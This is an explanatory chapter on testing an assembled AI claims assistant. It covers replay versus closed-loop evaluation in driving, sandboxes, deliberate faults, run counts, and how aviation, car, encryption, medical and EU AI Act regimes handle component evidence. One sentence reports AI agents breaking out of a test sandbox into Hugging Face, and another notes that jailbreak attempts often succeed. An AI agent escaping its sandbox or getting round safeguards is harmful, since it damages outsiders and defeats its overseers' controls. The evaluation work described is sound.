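Nobody can prove that the claims assistant will work, so the insurer has to test the assembled system. It could run last year's claims through the assistant on a spare computer, let the assistant pay real hospitals, or do something in between. More realistic tests generally cost more and take longer, and some put people at risk, so testers usually begin with the cheaper ones.

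### Replaying recorded inputs

The cheapest test replays past inputs to a system and compares its outputs with the right answers. Testers can repeat the test exactly and try a new version of the system within minutes. But the inputs come from situations that arose while somebody else was making the decisions, so a replay can mislead if the system's own actions would have changed what happened next.

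Driving researchers have measured this problem for years. In an *open-loop* test, a driving model receives images recorded while a person drove, and the tester compares the model's steering or planned path with the person's. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next image still shows the road from the middle of the lane, because that is where the person drove. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's steering moves the car, usually in a simulator, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position.

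Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer through a simulated town. They measured each model's average squared steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 journeys. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between error and success was 0.39 (ignoring the sign), so steering error accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in success. Leaving out the worse half tends to lower a correlation, but developers mostly need a test to choose between good models.

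Two of the models had similar errors on the recordings, yet one crashed on every journey and the other completed most of them. The first made a large mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error over hours of driving. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side, which resemble what a car sees when it is off course, the correlation between how well models did on the recordings and how well they drove rose to 0.77.

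Open-loop and closed-loop scores can even favour opposite designs. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners that choose a car's path. A simple learned planner scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test and 54 in the closed-loop test, while a rule-based planner scored 42 and 92. They then doubled the rule-based planner's open-loop score to 84, without changing its closed-loop score, by adjusting only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead, which the car's controller never used.

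Newer studies have looked for open-loop measures that predict driving better. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 models on longer and harder routes. The two best measures from 2018 predicted driving less well on these routes. One checks whether the model steers left, right or straight ahead as the person did, and the other counts errors that are large relative to the person's steering. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain did better.

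*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan made from a recorded scene, checking whether the car would collide, leave the road or fail to make progress. Bench2Drive has models drive 220 short routes in a simulator. The table compares the three studies, ignoring plus and minus signs.

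| Study | Measure on recorded data | Correlation with driving |
|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | The same, with side cameras | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | Left, right or straight | 0.22 |
| Aich and colleagues | Large relative errors | 0.56 |
| Aich and colleagues | Errors weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues | Distance from the person's path | 0.14 |
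| Wang, Jiang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

The last two figures are correlations between rankings of only seven and eight methods. The paper gives the first as 0.36, but the rankings in its table yield 0.14, and neither value differs significantly from zero. The 0.90 correlation is encouraging, although Aich and colleagues found that the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their own measure. A cautious planner called SafeDrive ranked third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth in driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

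A model can also score well on NAVSIM and still fail at something basic. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's recorded scenes, four of the models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. When the same models controlled the car in three realistic simulators, they completed only 9 to 68 per cent, even though the scoring was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed on 88 to 100 per cent of turns.

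The models could plan a turn from where a human driver would be, but did worse from positions they had reached themselves. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of recorded images, but in 12 per cent of images when the model was driving. Gao and colleagues then trained a model designed only for lane-keeping to make turns. Training on recordings raised its success rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, and further training on situations from its own driving raised it to 76 per cent.

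The claims assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it asks a hospital for another document, the claim will come back in a form that isn't in last year's files.

### Closed-loop simulation

A simulator lets mistakes accumulate and shows whether the system can recover. It can also reveal trade-offs. In a test described in *WorkIng* (2026), two driving models had almost the same overall score, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively and the other broke fewer rules. A recording cannot show this difference because it fixes how far the car travels.

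Simulation takes hours per model instead of minutes, and results vary between runs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that the same model's score on Bench2Drive varies by about 5 points out of 100, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

The simulated surroundings can also be wrong. Other cars that repeat their recorded movements may run into the tested car when it brakes where the original driver did not. According to *NuPlan* (2021), earlier work attributed most interventions in such simulations to this problem. The other cars can instead be given rules for reacting, but *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that its simulated traffic follows rules similar to those of one of the planners under test, which may give that planner an unfair advantage.

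Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so even the steering may not come from the model.

Developers may also unintentionally fit their models to one simulator. In the turning tests, five models were each tested on one benchmark that their developers had used for training or reporting results, and on two others. On average, they passed 64 per cent of turns on the benchmark their developers had used and 36 per cent on the other two. A result from a single simulator is therefore weak evidence about real roads.

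### Realistic sandboxes

For office software, testers can often build a working copy instead of a simulation. The 32-step cyber range was one such sandbox. The insurer's sandbox would need copies of its portal, databases and accounts, with invented patients and no connection to a bank.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a simulated workplace from 14 connected services. In one task, an agent reads an insurance policy and approves a claim, but the policy's limit changes after the agent has read it. The right payment is

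min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

Claude Opus 5 rechecked the policy and was right on all ten claims. Claude Sonnet 5 usually applied the old limit and was right on one. When the software showed the current policy before approval, Sonnet was right on nine. The difference was significant on its own but not after a correction for the study's other tests. A test that gives the model a fixed policy document could not have found this fault.

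A sandbox takes work to build and keep up to date, and it contains only the changes and mistakes its builders thought of. It also has to be properly isolated, or a test can harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Deliberate faults

Testers deliberately cause some faults that are too rare to wait for. The insurer could give the assistant the record of another patient with the same name and count how often the model or the clerk catches the error. This test takes little work once a sandbox exists, and it shows whether the rest of the system can handle the fault.

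Gao and colleagues used this method to find out why cars failed to turn. They chose turns that a model normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. The rotation made 18 to 32 per cent of the turns fail, depending on the model. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs, so small errors in direction mattered much more than small errors in position.

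A system that can recover from artificial faults may still fail on real ones. A model trained on recoveries from artificial faults completed 23 of 27 turns with a deliberate fault, while a model trained equally long without those recoveries completed 14. But the first model did no better than the second on turns without artificial faults in any of the three simulators. The insurer should therefore choose faults from its own records.

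### Users, silent running and staged release

Trials with users, like the medical trials, are slow but show whether the system helps people. Their results can be misleading because people may behave differently when they know they are being studied.

In *silent running*, which engineers often call shadow mode, the system processes live cases alongside the existing staff, but nobody acts on its output. The insurer would see what hospitals send this month, including new forms and bad scans, at no risk to patients. The insurer would need an extra connection to live data and assessors to review cases where the system and staff disagree.

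Silent running has the same weakness as a replay, because the staff's decisions still determine what happens next. It also doesn't show how the clerk would respond to the assistant. And if the insurer treats every disagreement as the assistant's mistake, it will count some of the assistant's correct decisions as errors.

In a staged release, the system controls a few real cases, then more if it does well. Only this test includes every part of the system and its setting, but failures affect real people. The first cases may be unusually easy, for instance if an insurer starts with its most organised hospital.

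Monitoring has to continue after release because models, users and connected software change. The evidence it produces can arrive late and be hard to interpret. A patient might appeal against an insurer's refusal months later, when the insurer has changed both the model and the screen.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and that test runs are independent and resemble real use. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

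n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 299 runs if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is. A tester who wants to allow one failure has to choose the larger number before starting. Opus made ten claims and all were correct, which rules out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

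An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a month would need three months of claims for 30,000 runs. At five minutes each, the runs would take 2,500 hours of a clerk's time. Repeating 30 claims a thousand times each would not be a valid substitute, because the runs would not be independent. Strictly, any change to the system also means starting the test again.

Testing components separately can reduce these numbers. Suppose a forbidden payment can go out only if the model attempts one and the payment software fails to block it. If the model attempts one on fewer than 1 per cent of claims, and the software misses fewer than 1 per cent of those attempts, forbidden payments will go out on fewer than 0.01 per cent of claims. The insurer can be 95 per cent confident of both limits by establishing each with 97.5 per cent confidence. This requires 368 failure-free runs for each component, or 736 in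 total instead of about 30,000.

The calculation fails if there is another way to make a forbidden payment, or if the test attempts are easier to block than the model's own. But without evidence about individual components, few organisations could say anything useful about failures this rare.

Component tests also let engineers concentrate on rare conditions. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog at dawn, 300 ordinary test drives have a 74 per cent chance of including no such encounter. Engineers can instead test the detector on as many photographs taken in fog as they can collect.

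### Finding the part that failed

If the assistant pays the wrong amount, the final result doesn't show whether the software fetched the wrong policy, the model misread it or the clerk approved a mistake. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, a paper from the software company Tessl, describes the same difficulty with coding agents. A single task can take hours, and a failed task gives little information about what to repair.

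One remedy is to change one part at a time and rerun the same cases. This doesn't always take many runs. In a second EnvOS task, an agent had to book a clinic appointment whose location had changed. Opus succeeded on 15 of 16 bookings when the screen showed the new location, and on 2 when the screen only reminded the agent to check. Thirteen bookings succeeded only with the first version, and none succeeded only with the second. If the two versions were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 4,000 times (2 × 0.5¹³).

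A change that improves one task may harm another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the instructions of a small model that answers questions from documents. The number of answers that met the requirements fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the 30 cases were variations on a smaller set. Even so, instructions also need testing whenever somebody edits them.

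Another remedy is to replace a part with a perfect stand-in. For the assistant, testers could supply the correct documents themselves, use senior assessors' decisions in place of the model's, or have an expert confirm the payments. With the success rates used earlier, and assuming independence, the results would be:

| Part replaced by a perfect stand-in | Success rate of the system |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
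| Fetching documents | 83% |
| Model | 86% |
| Entering payments | 84% |
| Clerk | 90% |

The gains from replacing parts one at a time will not always add up to the whole shortfall. If the software fetches the wrong policy and the clerk also makes a mistake on the same claim, replacing only one of them leaves the payment wrong. Testers can find such cases by replacing two parts together.

Gao and colleagues used a partial stand-in for the driving models. They corrected the direction of each plan during turns that had failed before, and 36 of 71 turns then succeeded. With corrections of the same size in a random direction, only three succeeded, so the improvement came from fixing the error, not just from disturbing the car. The other 35 failures must have had additional causes or needed a different correction.

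Developers can overrate a system if they forget that they tested it with a stand-in. Dauner and colleagues gave every planner perfect information about the road and other vehicles. This was sensible for comparing planners, but the best planner's score of 92 doesn't show how it would drive with real cameras.

### Singapore's guidance

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute in July 2026, gives advice on many of these choices. It advises testers to start with the risks of the particular system, including what happens if a safeguard fails, and then build an isolated copy of the real setting, with the same tools, filters, stored memory and means of access as users have.

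Test cases should resemble the system's actual work, cover all its main uses and failures, and include both ordinary and malicious users. Testers should score the steps as well as the outcome, and check whether the system did what it reported doing. They can check the order of an agent's actions if it has to follow a fixed procedure, but if it can choose its own method, they should check results, such as whether the right file changed.

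The institute proposes two ways to set a passing standard. Some failures are unacceptable whatever the average score, and developers must fix and retest them. For the rest, testers can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the same work. If the system does badly, component tests and logs can help testers find the cause. Testers can later reuse the same test cases for monitoring.

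This is sound advice, but it does not specify how many runs to make. Singapore AISI also acknowledges that results from different settings are hard to compare.

### Checking the test itself

A realistic test has many parts, and any of them can fail, so Kadu and colleagues check each task before an AI agent attempts it. They confirm that the planned change happens at the right moment and affects nothing else, and that the agent will receive the information it should. A simple script must complete the task, and a deliberately careless one must fail. The scoring program must also accept sound records and reject corrupted ones.

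After each run, the test is checked to see whether it worked as planned before the agent is scored. Separate code recalculates the results from saved records. These checks uncovered 11 faults during development, and in seven cases the faulty code had already produced a verdict on a model.

To test EnvOS's checks, Kadu and colleagues had another AI agent, which had seen the rules but not the code that implements them, create 39 corrupted records and 16 sound ones. EnvOS caught 25 of the corrupted records but counted 12 as clean, and it wrongly rejected three of the sound ones. A simple check of the logs caught only four corrupted records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, so the true error rate is uncertain. The insurer could still copy the method by adding deliberately faulty runs to its own test and counting how many its scoring catches.

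### A test plan for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer's present process pays 75 per cent of claims correctly at the first attempt. Before testing, the insurer decides that the assistant must do better than this, and that payments to unregistered accounts must occur on fewer than 0.01 per cent of claims. It could then plan the following tests:

| Test | Size |
|---|---|
| Fetching, deciding and entering, scored separately | 2,000 old claims |
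| Blocking of forbidden payments | 400 deliberate attempts |
| End-to-end test in a sandbox, with clerks | 400 other claims |
| Deliberate faults | 100 claims, 25 for each of four faults |
| Clerk trial | 800 judgements by 20 clerks |
| Silent running | One month, about 10,000 claims |
| Staged release | 100 claims, then 1,000, then all |

In the component test, each part works on what the previous part produced. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time will make about 100 wrong decisions on 2,000 claims. The clerk trial outlined earlier uses these 100 claims and another 100 that the model decided correctly. Four clerks judge each claim, two with the model's decision and two without. For the claims the model got wrong, this gives the insurer 200 judgements made with the model's decision and 200 made without it, enough to detect a difference of roughly 13 percentage points if the judgements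 are independent. Clerks may become suspicious when half the decisions are wrong, so the insurer should also check how they handle the 20 or so wrong decisions likely in the end-to-end test.

To pass the end-to-end test, the assistant must pay at least 315 of the 400 claims correctly. An assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time would pass fewer than one test in twenty, while one that is right 81 per cent of the time would pass about nine in ten. If the model attempts no forbidden payments in the 400 runs, and the software blocks all 400 deliberate attempts, the insurer can also rule out a forbidden-payment rate of 0.01 per cent, under the assumptions given earlier. If the model makes one attempt, the software must block about 510 deliberate attempts to rule out the same rate.

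The stopping rule also has to be in writing before the first run:

- Stop immediately if a forbidden payment gets through or a medical record reaches the wrong person. After fixing the cause, start the end-to-end test again with new claims.
- Stop at the 86th wrong result, because the assistant can no longer reach 315.
- Otherwise, complete all 400 runs. Do not stop early because the results look good, and do not add runs after a narrow failure.

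Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass by luck. An assistant with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The insurer should limit the number of attempts in advance and raise the passing mark if it allows more than one.

During silent running, senior assessors review every claim on which the assistant and the staff disagree, and 300 on which they agree, in case both are wrong. After full release, the assessors check 300 random claims each month. If the assistant got fewer than 225 right, the insurer returns the work to its staff and looks for the cause. A monthly check would trigger this about 97 per cent of the time if the assistant's success rate had fallen to 70 per cent, and well under 1 per cent of the time if it was still 81 per cent.

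## What regulators and standards accept as proof

The insurer's test plan may satisfy the insurer, but a regulator who was not present must decide how much of the evidence to accept. Regulators and standards bodies for aircraft, cars, encryption and medical devices have long faced this question, because companies in these industries often build products from parts that someone else has already tested.

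### Approved parts in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum performance standards, called technical standard orders, for particular types of aircraft equipment. A company that meets one receives an authorization to make the equipment. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, this authorization is "not an approval to install and use the article in the aircraft". The installer needs a separate approval, which depends on the requirements for the aircraft model.

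The standard may not cover everything a particular aircraft needs. Under the FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011), an installer can reuse the approved data wherever they match one of the aircraft's requirements, and the FAA will not evaluate those data again. The installer has to supply the remaining evidence, including evidence for anything missing from equipment that the FAA approved as incomplete and most of the evidence for functions that the standard does not mention.

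The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which is voluntary guidance, applies the same idea to software such as operating systems. A developer that follows it claims full, partial or no credit for each objective of DO-178B, an aviation software standard. The developer also records its assumptions and the work that remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system.

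The integrator gets full credit only if there is nothing left to do. Any remaining work makes the credit partial, even if the developer has explained exactly how to do it. The developer's assumptions must also hold. For example, if the developer assumed that the integrator would use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), an integrator who uses a different one gets no credit for the objectives that depend on that assumption.

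The integrator has to check the assumptions and complete the remaining objectives. The component's developer usually cannot do some of the tests, such as measuring whether the finished software has enough time and memory on the aircraft's computer, or having test pilots evaluate the cockpit. The FAA therefore accepts a component only as part of a project to approve a real product. In its acceptance letter, the FAA emphasises that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

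### Car parts developed without a car

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part before anyone has chosen the car it will go in. The standard calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, for instance that another computer will cut the power within a tenth of a second if the part reports a fault. The carmaker then has to confirm that these assumptions hold in the car's design. If one doesn't hold, someone has to change the car or the part. The assumptions serve the same purpose as those in the contracts for the braking car, although the standard does not require a mathematical proof.

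McDermid and colleagues have found this method difficult in practice. They give the example of a motor for an electric car. One carmaker might fit a motor to every wheel, while another might fit a single motor to the rear axle, so the same fault can have different effects. If the single motor suddenly slows, both rear wheels slow together, but if a motor on one wheel suddenly slows, the car may pull to one side. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement a customer might choose, which McDermid and colleagues consider harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer could not analyse them all.

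### Validated encryption inside a product

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. An accredited laboratory tests a module within a defined boundary, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart jointly validate the result.

The validation does not cover the product around the module. A messaging app could encrypt messages with a validated module and also save an unencrypted copy of each one, and the module's certificate would still be correct. Corsec, a consultancy, says in *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* that putting a validated module in a product does not make the product validated, although companies often advertise that their products contain one.

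NIST tells buyers to ask for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and states that the module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. Such a letter would rule out an app that encrypts some messages with other, unvalidated software, but not one that leaves some messages unencrypted. NIST also warns that a module does not meet the standard just because its encryption algorithms have certificates.

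Buyers also have to read the conditions on a certificate. Some modules meet the standard only in a particular mode of operation. Others have an interim validation, which means NIST checked the laboratory's report only for completeness. Interim certificates expire sooner than the usual five years.

### Medical devices that contain AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates finished medical devices, including any AI inside them. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays would be a medical device, but the claims assistant would not, because it settles payments and does not diagnose or treat anyone.

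In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers of AI-enabled devices to describe not just accuracy but also how the device fits into clinical work, what users see, and what could happen if someone misunderstands the output. It also asked them to explain where their data came from, report how well the device works for different groups of patients, and describe any plans to monitor it after release. In 2021, the FDA and British and Canadian regulators published principles that recommended judging how well the person and the model work together when a person is involved, not only how well the model performs alone.

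Makers get most AI devices onto the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a randomised trial. A program can meet that requirement without anyone knowing whether it improves patients' health, and even the large trial in Kenya left that question open.

A manufacturer may also build a device around another company's software. Under the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, the manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the whole device, even though it does not control how the other company develops the software.

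### How much credit a part receives

In aviation, cars and medical devices, testing a part can save work, but the company that assembles the product has to show that the whole product is safe. To help with this, the part's developer records the conditions on which the test evidence depends. FIPS 140 provides a weaker check, because the buyer has to find out whether the product uses the cryptographic module properly.

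The work of testing the claims assistant could be divided similarly. The model's developer could claim partial credit for coverage decisions, based on a 95 per cent success rate on a stated mix of claims when the software supplies the right documents. The insurer would check that both conditions hold and test the other steps.

Engineers can check some assumptions much more easily than others. An aircraft company knows which compiler it used, but an insurer cannot know whether next year's claims will resemble the test claims, so it has to keep checking after release.

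### The EU AI Act's models and systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. According to the Act's preamble, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because they need further components such as a user interface.

The Act divides the duties among three kinds of company:

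- **The model's developer** has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- **The system's provider**, which sells the system or puts it into use under its own name, has further duties if the system is *high-risk*. It has to manage the system's risks, make sure that people can oversee it, and show that it is suitably accurate, robust and secure. A good report on the model does not replace this assessment.
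- **The deployer**, which uses the system in its work, has to follow the provider's instructions, give the job of oversight to competent people, and monitor a high-risk system in use.

An insurer that builds its own assistant from a purchased model would be both provider and deployer.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The result is therefore not always a certification in the narrow sense, which requires a third party.

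Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The listed high-risk purposes include judging who is eligible for essential public benefits, including healthcare, and assessing risks and setting prices for health insurance. A private insurer's assistant that only settles claims does not clearly fit either description. The same software would probably be high-risk if a public health service used it to decide who was entitled to treatment.

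The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were originally due to apply in August 2026. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft proposal for certifying healthcare robots, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already come under other EU safety laws.

Eide and Holt would certify a robot for one task at a time, such as helping a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot would have to pass every critical requirement separately, so excellent navigation could not make up for poor fall detection. They have not yet evaluated a robot this way.

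### Developers' own frameworks

Many leading AI developers have also published safety frameworks, mostly with thresholds for what a model can do. McDermid and colleagues report that one threshold in the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework was the ability to fully automate cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure. Reaching a threshold was a reason for stronger safeguards.

Some rules also cover how a model is set up and deployed. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework called for capability tests with the best available harnesses and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It also covered new agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if OpenAI used them only internally. A major change in deployment, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), could require a new assessment.

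A voluntary 2025 code of practice for the AI Act calls for developers of the most powerful models to test them with tools and harnesses comparable to those they expect people to use.

These rules go well beyond testing a model in a chat, but they cover only the tools and uses the developer controls or can foresee. A developer could follow all of them without learning whether the insurer's software fetches the right record.

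McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get around a model's safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time, whereas safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of use. The two figures measure different things, and nobody can tell whether the first is acceptable without knowing what the system does.

### Why no single party has all the evidence

For the claims assistant, the model's developer knows how it trained the model and when it will change it. A software company may know how the harness chooses documents, while the insurer knows its policies and clerks. Only the hospital knows whether the scan took place.

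*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word *cascade* to describe how the effects of components build on one another. In its invented example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software then classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply for a crisis. The employee had described only a stressful moment, but becomes the subject of a formal report.

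Testing the language model alone would show that it replies suitably to a crisis. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal that it overreacts, but not whether the database, the classifier or their combination was responsible. Publishing the model's weights would not help much either, because the other parts could remain secret. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how information changes as it passes between components, as well as test models and finished applications.

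Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often such cascades cause harm. There is better evidence that researchers have paid little attention to them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI meets ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3 per cent assessed the model and 42.6 per cent its output, with some assessing both. About a quarter assessed how users interact with the output, but few covered interactions across the system. The search for papers ended in early 2024, so newer work may be more balanced.

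McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting upstream and downstream evidence in one safety case. The developer's evidence about a general model would support an argument about using it for a particular purpose, which would in turn support an argument about the complete system. For example, the developer might report that a driving model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar roads. Engineers would then have to find out whether French and German road signs differ enough to make the car choose a dangerous path. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the specific dangers a general weakness could cause still needs research.

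They would divide the regulators' work similarly. A maritime agency can judge software that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the staff to study every risk of the model inside it. A national AI regulator could study those risks and advise the maritime agency, which would report any problems that might affect other industries.

Companies may not want to share their evidence with one another, so the FAA lets a developer of reusable software place confidential material, such as source code, in escrow. The integrator can consult it there under agreed conditions without receiving a copy, but the FAA must be able to inspect everything. The developer also keeps a list of the companies that use the component, and they share reports of problems in service. AI developers could copy much of this, but it would be harder for a model with thousands of business customers, and a developer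 cannot list everyone who downloads an open model.

### What happens to a certificate after an update

Most of these regimes distinguish small or planned changes from larger ones, as the table shows.

| Regime | Small or planned change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, approved equipment | The manufacturer needs no further approval | The manufacturer needs a new authorization |
| FAA, reusable software | The acceptance letter does not cover the changed version | The same |
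| ISO 26262 | Engineers analyse the effects and repeat the affected work | The same, with more work to repeat |
| FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard | The laboratory retests the affected parts and the certificate is updated | The module needs the equivalent of a new validation |
| FDA | The manufacturer records the change or follows an approved plan | The manufacturer needs a new FDA review |
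| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The original assessment still applies | The provider needs a new assessment |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | The existing assessment usually still applies | OpenAI carries out a new assessment |

The eCFR's *§ 21.619 Design changes*, part of the US aviation regulations, classifies a change to approved equipment as major if it requires "a substantially complete investigation" of whether the equipment still meets the standard. The manufacturer must give the equipment a new model designation after a major change, but can keep the old one after a minor change.

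Under FIPS 140-2, changing more than 30 per cent of the security-relevant features meant the equivalent of a new validation, according to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) by the testing laboratory atsec. NIST waived its fee when a vendor was fixing a vulnerability. This matters because a company that fears losing its certificate may put off an urgent repair.

A percentage would not work well for a language model. Further training can change nearly all of a model's weights with little effect on its behaviour, while a few added instructions can have a large effect, as they did in Commey's experiment.

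The FDA's method suits AI better because the manufacturer can agree changes with the FDA in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. For example, an approved plan might let the manufacturer of an X-ray program retrain its model on images from new scanners, provided that the model still finds at least 92 per cent of tumours in a specified test. If a retrained model meets that threshold and the plan's other conditions, the manufacturer can release it without another FDA review. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to start offering a program meant for adults for use on children.

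The AI Act also allows for planned changes. A provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The provider of a high-risk claims system could therefore describe in its first assessment how it will test and introduce new versions of the model.

Such a plan works only if the provider knows when the model changes. Aviation has the same problem with minor changes, which may show up only as a new software version. The FAA makes the holder of the installation approval responsible for checking whether these changes affect the aircraft's compliance, and advises the holder to keep a list of the versions it has checked. The insurer could do the same if its contract required the model's developer to announce each new version and keep the old one available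 until the insurer finished testing.

A certificate can also lapse even if nobody has changed the component. If the FAA orders a correction to any system that contains a reusable component, the component may lose its reusable status in every other project. The equivalent for a widely used language model would be a serious failure at one insurer that led every other insurer using the model to review its own evidence.
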